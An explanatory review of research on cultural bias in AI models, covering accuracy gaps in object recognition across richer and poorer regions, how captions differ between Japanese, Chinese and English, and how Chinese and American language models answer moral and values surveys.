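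Nwatu and colleagues also tried describing what an object is for instead of naming it. For example, they described a bed as an object that provides a place to sleep. They measured recall, the share of the correct photographs that a model found. The gap in recall between richer and poorer homes narrowed by a median of 6 percentage points for CLIP and 11 for SigLIP 2, a model from 2025. However, CLIP's overall recall fell, partly because it matched some descriptions to the wrong objects. For example, it found dishes and cutlery when the description was of an object that cleans dishes.

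English affects the training photographs as well as the test labels. Developers often build collections by searching the web for English words, which misses pictures tagged in other languages. DeVries and colleagues searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for "wedding" and "spices" in English and Hindi and got visibly different pictures in each language.

### A more controlled set of photographs

*GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) avoided several of these problems by commissioning new photographs. More than 4,500 paid workers in six regions took 61,940 pictures of 40 kinds of object. They were asked to use good lighting and to show the object clearly, filling at least a quarter of the picture.

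CLIP was still 85.8% accurate on photographs from Europe but only 78.7% accurate on those from Africa, so poor photography is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The gaps are usually larger on Dollar Street. *DIG In* (2023) notes that this collection concentrates on poor and remote places and sets no minimum object size, which probably explains part of the difference.

The results for Asia suggest that income doesn't explain everything either. CLIP was 79.9% accurate on photographs from East Asia, mainly China, Japan and South Korea, and 81.9% accurate on those from Southeast Asia, mainly Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand. The East Asian countries are richer on average, so if wealth alone mattered, CLIP should have done better on their photographs. Stoves were one of the difficult objects. CLIP was 95% accurate on stoves from the Americas and 67% accurate on those from East Asia. The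 workers' own incomes may not have matched their countries' averages, but it seems more likely that stoves look different in the two regions.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

More accurate models do not necessarily perform more evenly across regions. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 models in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* On Dollar Street, the gap between Europe and Africa more than tripled from the weakest models to the best, because accuracy rose almost twice as fast on European photographs as on African ones. Some widening is unsurprising, since a model that recognises very little can't have a large gap. The gap showed no clear trend on GeoDE. The best CLIP model had a gap of 17.0 points on Dollar Street and 6.5 on GeoDE.

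More recent results show some improvement. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that Meta's vision model of the same name was 23% less accurate on photos from Dollar Street's low-income homes than on those from its highest-income homes. The model's accuracy differed by over 14% between Europe and Africa, compared with over 17% for its predecessor on the same test. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

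Models from the same country can also differ greatly. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) tested how well vision-language models could guess where a photograph was taken. LLaVA's accuracy at naming the city was 12.5% lower for developing cities than for developed ones, while the gap for Google's Gemini was only 0.8%. Both models come from the United States, so the developer's country can't explain the difference. However, a model could be good at guessing cities and bad at naming household objects such as stoves, or the reverse.

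### Adding photographs from other regions

As with faces, the strongest evidence comes from changing the training photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues took a network that had already learned visual features and trained only its last layer to name objects. They trained one version on 38,353 ImageNet photographs. For the other, they replaced 29,820 of these with the same number of GeoDE photographs from all six regions. They tested both on other GeoDE photographs.

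| Region | ImageNet only | With GeoDE photographs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 62.7% | 86.7% | 24.0 points |
| East Asia | 63.3% | 86.4% | 23.1 points |
| Southeast Asia | 67.3% | 86.5% | 19.2 points |
| West Asia | 69.4% | 88.2% | 18.8 points |
| The Americas | 68.6% | 89.1% | 20.5 points |
| Europe | 69.9% | 90.0% | 20.1 points |

The accuracy gap between European and African photographs shrank from 7.2 points to 3.3. But accuracy on European photographs also rose, by 20.1 points, so most of Africa's gain probably came from training on pictures taken in the same style as the test. Errors fell by about 67% for Europe and 64% for Africa, so Africa did not benefit more proportionally.

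Two further tests strengthen the evidence that the region of the training photographs matters. When the researchers added photographs from one region at a time, accuracy rose more in that region than in Europe. Training with photographs from all six regions also raised average accuracy on 13 kinds of object in Dollar Street from 60% to 69%. Matching the style of GeoDE could not have produced that improvement.

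Richards and colleagues did the reverse, retraining the last layer of a network on Dollar Street photographs and testing it on GeoDE as well. The regional gap on GeoDE fell by about two thirds, from 4.9 points to 1.6, while errors there fell by about a third.

*No Filter* (2024) compared models pretrained on worldwide data with models pretrained only on English data, and found that the English filter disproportionately reduced accuracy on pictures from low-income and non-Western homes. The filter changes both the language of the captions and the origin of the pictures. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) separates the two by translating all the captions into English, and finds that pictures from the non-English web still help. A developer in any country who filters out non-English captions may therefore limit what a model can recognise, even if the model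 will only be used in English.

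## Describing pictures in Japanese, Chinese and English

A model that recognises everything in a photograph still has to choose what to mention and in what order. In some experiments, Japanese viewers said more about the background of a scene than American viewers did, so researchers have looked for the same difference in vision-language models. The models are often more likely to start with the background when they write in Japanese. But translating an English caption into Japanese has the same effect, so the difference probably comes mostly from Japanese word order. There is better evidence that the languages in a model's pretraining affect how it interprets a picture.

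### Japanese and American viewers

In 2001 the psychologists Takahiko Masuda and Richard Nisbett showed Japanese and American students animated underwater scenes and asked them to describe what they had seen. According to *Culture and Vision*, a City University of New York textbook chapter, the Americans typically began with large, bright, moving things such as the biggest fish. The Japanese began with the background and recalled 60% more about it. They were also twice as likely to describe relationships, such as a frog climbing on weeds.

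Psychologists call the American pattern analytic attention, which focuses on a central object and the category it belongs to. Holistic attention takes in the whole scene. *Culture and systems of thought* (2001) argued that Westerners tend to be analytic and East Asians holistic, and speculated that the difference came from their social systems.

*Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (Berger and Ponti, 2024) reports that Senzaki, Masuda and Ishii (2014) found the same difference in descriptions between Canadian and Japanese participants, using modified versions of the underwater scenes. Masuda also worked on the earlier study, so this was not an independent replication.

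Tests of perception have given weaker results. *Do Easterners and Westerners Differ in Visual Cognition?* (Hakim, Simons and colleagues, 2017) repeated three well-known experiments with a substantially larger sample of American and Asian students, and found little evidence of consistent differences. The tasks measured whether people focus on wholes or parts, how they judge the length of lines, and how well they spot changes in a picture. All the students were living in the United States, which may have made the groups more alike. But a study of almost a thousand people in 11 countries also found no clear East-West divide, according to the University of the Philippines' *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that “Western” respondents favor analytic thinking* (2026). Filipino participants performed much like Slovakian ones. That study used patterns and shapes, so it doesn't rule out a difference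 with natural scenes, which the eye-tracking study *Culture Modulates Eye-Movements to Visual Novelty* did report.

We can therefore be more confident that Japanese and American people describe scenes differently than that they see them differently. Grammar could explain a difference in descriptions. Tajima and Duffield (2010), in *Japanese Versus Chinese Differences in Picture Description and Recall*, proposed testing this by comparing Japanese speakers with Chinese speakers. A holistic East Asian way of seeing should lead both groups to favour the background. If only the Japanese speakers did so, their language would be a more likely cause.

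### Captions that start with the background

In *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models*, Sabir, Gasper and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in models. They used 5,000 photographs from COCO, a large collection of mostly Western everyday scenes, and kept only those in which several object detectors agreed on the contents. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 3 wrote captions in English and Japanese, and VILA-JP, a model trained specifically for Japanese, wrote them in Japanese.

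GPT-4o classified each caption as holistic if it began with the background or analytic if it began with an object. The researchers did not count how many background details or objects each caption mentioned. GPT-4o classified the captions twice, once after seeing five random example captions and once after seeing three examples of each kind. The table shows the share of captions classified as holistic.

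| Model and language | Five random examples | Six balanced examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 19.2% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o, Japanese | 23.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B, English | 14.5% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, Japanese | 13.5% | 21.1% |
| VILA-JP, Japanese | 13.9% | 16.9% |

When the classifier used balanced examples, Japanese raised the holistic share by 8.8 points for GPT-4o and 7.6 points for Gemma. With random examples, the share rose by only 4.4 points for GPT-4o and fell by a point for Gemma. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of examples.

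Three native Japanese speakers also rated 200 Japanese captions. They classified 17.8% of GPT-4o's captions as holistic, while GPT-4o classified 29% that way. Because they didn't rate captions in the other language, it is unclear whether people would find any difference between the two.

VILA-JP, the only one of these models trained specifically for Japanese, started with the background less often than GPT-4o did in English. If models inherited holistic attention from Japanese training, VILA-JP should have done so most often. Sabir and colleagues conclude that models reproduce cultural behaviour from their training data, but they also suggest that VILA-JP has an English bias.

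The photographs made a larger difference than the language. On 1,000 photographs taken in Japan, GPT-4o's holistic share with balanced examples was 57.6% in English and 73.4% in Japanese. The increase over the COCO photographs may not be due to the scenes being Japanese, because the researchers selected the COCO photographs for their clearly detectable objects but deliberately included many scenes with prominent backgrounds in the Japanese set.

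Japanese scenes may encourage people to look around more. Ueda and Komiya (2012), in *Cultural Adaptation of Visual Attention*, found that people moved their eyes over a wider area after viewing Japanese scenes, but not after American ones. Berger and Ponti found that, in all 31 languages they studied, people mentioned more objects when describing photographs from Japan than photographs from English-speaking places. If Japanese scenes contain more to describe, a model could write more holistic captions for them without having a Japanese vantage point.

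### What translation changes

Sabir and colleagues also ran a test that separates language from vision. They took English captions written by people, and Japanese versions that they describe as professional translations, and machine-translated each set into the other language and back. The table shows the share of captions that GPT-4o classified as holistic.

| Starting language | Original | Translated into the other language | Translated back |
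|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.3% | 27.5% | 15.2% |
| Japanese | 27.5% | 16.3% | 26.6% |

Translating the English captions into Japanese raised the holistic share by about 15 points, the entire original difference between the languages. The translation program worked only from the text, so the increase can't have come from more attention to the background of the photograph.

One of VILA-JP's captions shows why this happens. In Japanese word order, it reads roughly "in a dry field, grass-eating zebras". It was classified as "background first" because the field comes before the zebras. The natural English version, "zebras eating grass in a dry field", describes the same scene but puts the animals first.

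Word order alone could therefore explain why GPT-4o's captions seemed more holistic in Japanese. Its English and Japanese captions differed by 8.8 points, less than the difference that translation alone produced. Its Spanish captions were about as analytic as its English ones, but that fits either a cultural or a grammatical explanation. Turkish would be a better test because, like Japanese, it tends to put descriptions of place before the main noun, but it is not an East Asian language.

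### What the captions mention

One way to avoid the problem of word order is to translate all the captions into English and count what they mention. Berger and Ponti did this for COCO photographs that both English and Japanese speakers had described. About 2,100 people had written the Japanese captions. For each kind of thing, the researchers calculated the share of each photograph's captions that mentioned it, then averaged those shares over all the photographs.

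English captions mentioned buildings 1.42 times as often as Japanese captions, furniture 1.39 times and bodies of water 1.27 times. Japanese captions mentioned clothing 2.09 times as often, body parts 1.51 times and mountains 1.42 times. Buildings, furniture and water are often part of the background, so these results don't suggest that Japanese speakers generally mention the background more. The instructions may have affected the results, though, because only the English writers were told to leave out unimportant details.

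In *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) compared captions written in seven languages by people and two AI systems. They translated the captions into English and used a language model to extract the objects, their attributes and the relationships between them. The table shows the average number of different objects in a set of three captions of the same photograph.

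| Language | People | Google's Vertex captioning service |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.59 | 3.65 |
| French | 2.92 | 3.51 |
| German | 3.16 | 3.60 |
| Russian | 3.03 | 3.86 |
| Chinese | 2.99 | 3.46 |
| Japanese | 3.41 | 3.13 |
| Korean | 2.71 | 3.18 |

People named the most objects in Japanese, but Google's service named the fewest in Japanese, so it evidently didn't learn this from Japanese speakers. One possible reason is that developers often train models on captions machine-translated from English, which lack details that Japanese speakers would have mentioned but the English writer left out. *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity Across Languages* (2025) found that rewriting such captions to be more like those of native speakers improved a model's results in German and Japanese.

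Sets of human-written captions in three languages named 46% more objects than sets in one language. For captions written by the AI systems, the difference was about 22%. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that speakers of different languages focus on different things. But some of the difference between the human sets may come from the individual writers rather than their languages. Berger and Ponti point out that the collection had only two writers per language, so a set in three languages would include more people than a set in one.

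A training experiment by Ye and colleagues gives stronger evidence that models learn what to mention from captions. They trained copies of a captioning model on the same 1,800 photographs, but with English translations of captions that Google's service had written in different languages. They then scored each copy from 0 to 1 on how well the content of its captions matched captions for new photographs.

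| Original language of the training captions | Match with captions originally in English | Match with captions originally in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.271 | 0.229 |
| Japanese | 0.212 | 0.266 |

The interaction is (0.271 − 0.229) − (0.212 − 0.266) = 0.096, and the advantage reverses. The researchers got similar results with captions written by people. The photographs and the network were the same throughout, so the captions must have caused the difference.

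The developer's country is a less reliable guide. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe complex scenes in Chinese and English. ERNIE named 12.31 objects on average and GPT-4o named 8.66, as you might expect if a Chinese model were more holistic. But the models named more objects in English (10.90) than in Chinese (10.06), the opposite of what would happen if using Chinese made them more holistic.

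Both patterns reversed when the companies' image generators drew landscapes. OpenAI's generator included more objects than Baidu's, and Chinese prompts produced more objects than English ones. The study tested only one model from each country on each task, so these differences may have little to do with culture. It also counted all objects, so a higher count could reflect longer descriptions rather than more attention to the background.

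### Pretraining language and prompt language

The language of a prompt can change a model's political answers, so it might also change how a model interprets a picture. Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *See It from My Perspective*, tested whether this depends on the languages in pretraining. They measured Western bias as a ratio:

Western bias = performance on Western examples / performance on East Asian examples

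A value of 1 means a model does equally well on both sets of examples, and 2 means it does twice as well on the Western ones. Nearly all the existing models tested had a Western bias in naming household objects, answering questions about pictures and identifying the emotions that paintings evoke. Prompting in Chinese reduced the bias in only 15 of 30 comparisons.

The researchers then built their own models so that they could change one part at a time. Every model used the same vision encoder, OpenAI's CLIP, but some used Llama 2 as their language model and others used Baichuan2, from a Chinese company. The two language models were the same size and had trained on about the same amount of text. Llama 2's text was mostly English, while Baichuan2's was a balanced mix of English and Chinese.

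The most informative test used paintings that evoked a positive emotion in most English-speaking annotators and a negative one in most Chinese-speaking annotators, or the reverse, so no single answer could match both groups. The table shows the Western bias on these paintings.

| Language model | English prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.45 | 2.47 |
| Baichuan2 | 2.71 | 1.23 |

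Prompting in Chinese reduced the bias in both the Llama 2 and Baichuan2 models, but much more in Baichuan2. The same was true for questions about pictures from English-speaking countries and China. With Chinese prompts, the bias was 1.50 for the Llama 2 model and 1.17 for the Baichuan2 one.

The two columns of the table seem to differ in more than prompt language, because the models in each column had also learned to connect pictures with text in that column's language. A version of Baichuan2 trained on captions in both languages allows a cleaner comparison. Its bias was 5.50 with English prompts and about 1.2 with Chinese ones, so prompt language alone can make a large difference.

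That version also weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that Chinese pretraining reduces Western bias even when the prompt is in English. Across all the paintings, with English prompts, Baichuan2 was less biased than Llama 2 when both had learned from English captions only (1.98 against 2.20), but more biased when both had learned from captions in two languages (3.40 against 2.65). Chinese pretraining may help a model take a Chinese speaker's view when prompted in Chinese without making its English answers less Western.

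Word order can't explain these results, because the researchers scored only which emotion the model chose. They also used the logit lens, a technique that converts a model's intermediate calculations into the nearest words. Llama 2's calculations corresponded to English words even when it was writing Chinese. Baichuan2's corresponded to words in both languages, and were closer to the reasons that Chinese-speaking annotators gave for their emotions.

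The language mix is a plausible cause, but Llama 2 and Baichuan2 come from different companies and differ in other ways. Ananthram and colleagues compared only one model of each kind. Their tests also measure whether a model's answers match those of a group of people, not how much it attends to the background.

### Describing and perceiving

If a model mentions the background earlier in Japanese, it may be attending to the picture differently or just following the conventions of Japanese writing. In models such as LLaVA, the vision encoder processes the picture the same way whatever the language of the prompt, so any effect of that language must arise in the language model. There, attention weights determine how much each part of the picture contributes to the next word, and researchers can measure them directly.

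*The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares how InternVL3.5, a Chinese model, attends to the same picture when asked equivalent questions in different languages. The test used 100 pictures and ten languages, including Japanese and Korean, and measured the model's attention just before it began to answer. The average similarity between languages was 0.951, where 1 means an identical pattern. Japanese was close to the average, at 0.948.

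This makes a radically different Japanese way of looking unlikely, but a smaller difference is still possible. Suppose a model gives 60% of its attention to an object and 40% to the background in one language, and 45% and 55% in another. Treating each pair as a list of two numbers, the similarity is

(0.60 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.55) / (√(0.60² + 0.40²) × √(0.45² + 0.55²)) ≈ 0.96

A similarity of about 0.95 could therefore hide a large shift towards the background. Zheng and colleagues did not measure attention to objects and backgrounds separately, and their comparison did not include English.

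Their study also suggests that a model's words affect where it attends. The similarity in attention between languages was 0.949 when the model wrote its own descriptions and 0.960 when the researchers made it follow translations of the same description, a 22% reduction in the difference. A Japanese sentence that opens with a beach may direct the model's attention to the beach, so attention measured during writing could be a result of word order rather than its cause. Measuring attention before the first word avoids this problem.

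In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues slightly altered the model's internal state to make it answer Japanese prompts in English. The Japanese answers had mentioned 54% of the objects annotators had listed for each picture, and the English ones mentioned 55%, so coverage hardly depended on the language of the answer. Coverage rose more for Korean, from 44% to 53%.

Older models can show larger differences in attention. *CLAIM* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that some layers of LLaVA-1.5 gave up to about 32% less attention to the relevant part of a picture when the question was not in English. This seems to be a lack of skill rather than a cultural style, since even a holistic viewer should look at the bird when asked whether the picture contains one. Making the model's attention more like its attention in English also made its answers more accurate.

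A change-detection test would separate perception from description more directly. Researchers could show a model two versions of a photograph that differ in either the main object or the background, and ask in Japanese and English which of four listed changes had occurred. The model would answer with a single letter, so word order could not affect the result. If it spotted object changes equally well in both languages but spotted background changes better in Japanese, that would be evidence of a difference in perception. None of the studies cited here ran such a test on a model.

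To find out whether the developer's region matters, researchers would need to give the test to several Japanese and several American models, each in both Japanese and English. If they tested the Japanese models only in Japanese and the American models only in English, they couldn't tell whether a difference came from the developer or the language.

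## Moral survey answers from Chinese and American language models

Researchers can compare models more directly on moral questions than on pictures, because thousands of people in China and the United States have answered the same surveys. In a comparison of twenty models, the Chinese ones answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and the developer's country made very little difference. Some studies have found that models' answers reflect the values of the developer's country, but those studies tested fewer models and used weaker human data for comparison.

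### Two surveys of moral views

The World Values Survey has studied people's beliefs since 1981 and covers 55 countries (Libovický, 2026, *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*). Haslett and colleagues used 19 of the 290 questions in its seventh round. In each, people rate an action, such as divorce, euthanasia or terrorism, from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Chinese respondents' answers are missing for some other parts of the survey, including questions about political regimes, so the comparison covers everyday ethics and not politics.

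The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0 has 36 statements, six for each of six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (people should get what they earn), loyalty, authority and purity. People rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them. One loyalty statement is about teaching children to be loyal to their country.

Early studies gave surveys like these almost entirely to American models. Atari and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT models' answers most resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Durmus and colleagues found the same year that models represented some countries poorly even when told which country to speak for. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) summarises both results. Without Chinese models to compare, researchers couldn't tell whether the Western lean came from American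 developers or from something that developers everywhere share.

### How to compare two sets of answers

Some people give high ratings to almost everything. To remove this habit, Haslett and colleagues standardised each set of answers, which means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each model's answers and each person's:

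cosine similarity = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the model's and the person's standardised ratings of action i. A result of 1 means the two have the same pattern of answers, 0 means the patterns are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite.

The table gives an invented example with three actions. The number in brackets is the distance from that respondent's own average. Dividing by the standard deviation would not change the result, so the example leaves it out.

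| | Divorce | Homosexuality | Corporal punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 8 (+2) | 9 (+3) | 1 (−5) |
| American respondent | 7 (+2) | 5 (0) | 3 (−2) |
| Chinese respondent | 6 (+2) | 2 (−2) | 4 (0) |

The model's similarity to the American is

(2 × 2 + 3 × 0 + (−5) × (−2)) / (√38 × √8) ≈ 0.80

and its similarity to the Chinese respondent is

(2 × 2 + 3 × (−2) + (−5) × 0) / (√38 × √8) ≈ −0.11

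If the American had rated every action two points lower, the similarity would still be 0.80. The measure therefore depends on which actions people find more acceptable than others, and not on how strict they are overall.

### Twenty models, two languages and three personas

Haslett and colleagues gave both surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models in English and in Chinese. In each language, the models answered with no persona, as someone from China, and as someone from the United States. The researchers asked every question 20 times in each of these six conditions and averaged the answers. They compared the models' answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American people for the moral foundations survey, and 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people for the World Values Survey.

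Without a persona, all twenty models answered the moral foundations survey more like Americans, by about 0.175 on average, with no detectable difference between Chinese and American models. On the World Values Survey, the shared lean towards Americans (0.30) was ten times as large as the interaction with the developer's country (0.03).

Chinese prompts and personas reduced the lean but did not remove it. The next table shows how much each switch from American to Chinese reduced it. The figures are twice the study's regression coefficients, because each switch affects similarity to both groups of people.

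| Switch from American to Chinese | World Values Survey | Moral foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the questions | 0.084 | 0.034 |
| Persona | 0.076 | 0.028 |
| Developer's country | 0.016 | 0.008 |

On the World Values Survey, the language of the questions mattered about five times as much as the developer's country. But by these figures, even a Chinese model answering in Chinese as a Chinese national would still lean towards Americans by roughly 0.2.

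Without a persona, five models (Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2 and ERNIE 4.5) refused at least one World Values Survey question, such as whether abortion is justifiable, in all 20 attempts. The main analysis of that survey therefore covers only 15 models. With a persona, all but three models answered every question, and the models still differed from Chinese respondents on the same questions.

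The moral foundations survey separates the two populations less cleanly than the World Values Survey does, because even the Chinese participants' average answers leaned slightly towards the American ones.

### The questions behind the lean

To find out what produced the lean, the researchers removed one moral concern or question at a time and recalculated the similarities. On the moral foundations survey, only removing care reduced the models' lean toward the American participants, by 0.056, or about a third. American participants and the models rated care above every other concern, while Chinese participants gave it only average ratings. Removing authority or loyalty increased the lean.

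On the World Values Survey, four questions contributed most:

| Question removed | Reduction in the lean | Chinese respondents, compared with Americans and the models |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 0.028 | Less accepting |
| Corporal punishment | 0.025 | More accepting |
| Casual sex | 0.019 | Less accepting |
| Claiming benefits without being entitled to them | 0.018 | More accepting |

If these effects simply add up, the four questions account for about a third of the lean. The rest is spread more thinly over the other questions. On homosexuality, the Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more accepting than the American ones, the opposite of what you would expect if they had inherited their home country's values.

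A comparison with only two populations can't show that the models' values are specifically American. A model that answered like a typical Swede might also be closer to Americans than to Chinese people. Haslett and colleagues describe the pattern as a liberal perspective, which many Americans don't share.

### Results from other surveys

Other surveys have also found a Western lean in Chinese models. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025) used a 24-question survey by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and power distance (how far people accept inequality of power). The paper measured each model's distance from a country by adding up the differences between their six scores. Two DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China in both English and Chinese, with or without a persona. DeepSeek-V3's distance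 from the United States was just 68.5 when it answered in English without a persona.

The American models were less consistent. GPT-4's English answers were closer to China's (127.75) than to those of the United States (191.75), and GPT-4.1's Chinese answers were close to China's. Luther and Brown collected only 20 sets of answers for each condition, at a setting that makes a model's answers unusually random. They also asked what the average person feels, which may measure a model's beliefs about people more than its own values.

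Nguyen and Ahmad placed models on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which turns answers to ten survey questions into a position on two axes, one from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. All ten models that answered enough questions were on the self-expression side. The four Chinese models averaged 2.80 on that axis and the six Western ones 3.09, a small difference given that the Western models alone ranged from 0.88 to 6.05. The Chinese models were more secular on average, but only because of two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Without them, the Chinese average was close to zero, much like the Western average.

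### Studies that found a larger effect of origin

*Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is often cited as evidence that Chinese models have Chinese values. The researchers gave 472 moral dilemmas in Chinese to two Chinese models, ChatGLM2 and ERNIE, and two American ones, ChatGPT and Gemini, then ranked the principles behind each model's choices. Public safety and social order ranked high for ERNIE, while respecting individual wishes ranked high for the American models. The researchers interpreted this as collectivism in the Chinese models and individualism in the American ones.

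The human data complicate this conclusion. Thirty Chinese university students answered the same dilemmas, and their choices most resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The students' ranking of principles was closest to ChatGLM's, but each model's ranking left out the choices it had marked as uncertain. ChatGLM had marked 43% of its choices as uncertain and the other three models had marked none, so ChatGLM's ranking is based on a much narrower selection of dilemmas.

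The study also had no American participants, so it can't show whether Chinese models are relatively closer to Chinese people. The American models may simply have been better at the task. ChatGPT correctly judged 93% of a list of negative moral terms to be immoral, compared with 74% for ChatGLM and 69% for ERNIE.

Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues found a much larger difference in *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (2025). They wrote 200 questions about individualism and power distance, and scored the answers from −2 to +2. GPT-4 scored 1.21 on individualism and ERNIE Bot scored −0.89. In one dilemma, a software engineer must choose between a project that could make her career and helping her team meet a deadline. GPT-4 recommended prioritizing her own project, and ERNIE Bot recommended helping the team.

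This apparently complete reversal comes from one model per country, and the researchers asked each question only once. It's unclear which Chinese model they used, because their methods section only gives ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen as examples. They also compared the models with Hofstede's published country scores, not with people's answers to the same questions. Luther and Brown used Hofstede's scores too, but found that GPT-4 was closer to China. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-4, but the contradiction suggests that the result depends heavily on the questions.

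*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 in English and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 in Chinese. It used 281 statements from an online debate site, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". The American and Chinese models differed in the same direction as American and Chinese people on all six of Hofstede's cultural dimensions.

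However, that headline result uses only the statements on which the two pairs disagreed. Suppose they agreed on 90 statements out of 100, and eight of the other ten differed in the expected direction. The models would be nearly identical overall, but a chart of only those ten statements would make them look culturally very different.

The study also gives each model's average over all the relevant statements, on a scale from −2 to +2. The table compares the average of the two Chinese models with that of the two American ones. The last column shows how far apart the two American models were.

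| Dimension | Chinese minus American, each in its own language | Chinese minus American, all in English | GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | +0.08 | +0.17 | 0.42 |
| Individualism | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.20 |
| Achievement and success | +0.18 | +0.13 | 0.25 |
| Avoiding uncertainty | +0.01 | −0.13 | 0.74 |
| Long-term orientation | +0.23 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| Indulgence | −0.14 | −0.16 | 0.36 |

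Most of these differences are in the direction that Hofstede's scores predict, so there may be a small effect of origin. But on every dimension, the two American models differed more from each other than the American average differed from the Chinese average. The largest difference between the countries, on long-term orientation, disappeared when all the models answered in English. The same four models also helped decide which cultural value each statement measured, and no Chinese speaker checked the translations.

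*LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested a broader sample of four Chinese and four American models. Its benchmark includes open-ended questions, which Karinshak and colleagues consider more promising than fixed answers for studying cultural values. Hu and colleagues cite *LLM-GLOBE* as evidence that Chinese models are more collectivist. Haslett and colleagues asked only for numbers, so they could have missed a difference that appears mainly in longer answers.

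Longer answers and unstandardised ratings can also mislead. In Hu and colleagues' text tasks, ERNIE 4.5 put more blame for a worker's lateness than GPT-4o did on both collective causes, which East Asians tend to blame, and the individual, whom North Americans tend to blame. When asked about ideal feelings, it also gave higher ratings to both calm ones, which Chinese people tend to prefer, and excited ones, which Americans tend to prefer. A general tendency to give higher ratings would explain all four results without any difference in values.

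### Knowing about a culture and sharing its values

Chinese models answer questions about Chinese culture more accurately than American models. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models*, gave six Chinese and four American models 629 questions on subjects such as history, poetry and opera. They turned off web search so that the models had to rely on their training. The Chinese models' average accuracy was higher by 6.5 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, 10.7 on fill-in-the-blank questions and 16.4 on short-answer questions.

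The short-answer questions produced some of the clearest differences. GPT-5.1 got 20.69% of them right, compared with 82.76% for Kimi K2, a Chinese model. When asked to recite three poems about the winter solstice, GPT-5.1 gave one about the Cold Food Festival and another about snow on a river. There were only 29 of these questions, so each counted for more than three percentage points.

Kimi K2 also answered all 600 other questions correctly. Some of them may have been in its training data, since the researchers took them from a public online collection. The test had no equivalent questions about American culture, so the Chinese models could have been better at this kind of quiz in general. But different training data is a more likely explanation, because the American models included some of the strongest available.

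A model can have extensive knowledge of Chinese culture without having typical Chinese values. Knowledge of Tang dynasty poems also differs from knowledge of what people in China think of divorce today. Persona prompts come closer to testing knowledge of current attitudes, because the model has to predict how a Chinese person would answer. On the World Values Survey, Chinese personas moved American models' answers towards those of Chinese respondents slightly more than they moved Chinese models' answers. On the moral foundations survey, personas worked better when they matched the model's own country. Chinese models' greater knowledge of Chinese history and literature therefore gave them no consistent advantage at answering like a Chinese person.

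Models' answers may also not fully reflect the information they have about national differences. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models gave very similar answers for different countries, close to the middle of the scales, while real countries differed much more.

### Whether the answers are stable enough to trust

The most serious objection to all these surveys is that small changes in the questions can change a model's answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five Western models 180 opinion questions. They reversed the order of the answer options, and asked for either a number or the full text of an answer. These changes often shifted the results by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

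In another test, GPT-4o had to choose between saving lives in different countries. When it had to pick a country, it seemed to value some nationalities more than others, but it picked "no preference" every time that option was available. A survey without a neutral option can therefore create an apparent bias.

How closely a model's answers match those of a country's people also depends on how it generates them. Libovický measured how far models' answers were from those of people in several countries, on a scale where the United States and Britain were 0.009 apart and Germany and Iran 0.069. When the French model Mistral reasoned before answering, its distance from Americans was 0.022 if it chose its words with some randomness and 0.188 if it always chose the most likely next word. The larger figure is more than twice the distance between Germany and Iran.

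Nguyen and Ahmad measured instability for each model and question with a noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

Suppose a model's rating typically varies by 0.3 points between runs and 0.9 between wordings, while different models' average ratings vary by 1 point. The ratio of noise to differences between models is then 1.2, so the noise is larger than the differences a researcher wants to measure. This ratio was above 1 in 42% of cases. Making the prompt friendlier or more combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the cultural map, about the distance between some countries.

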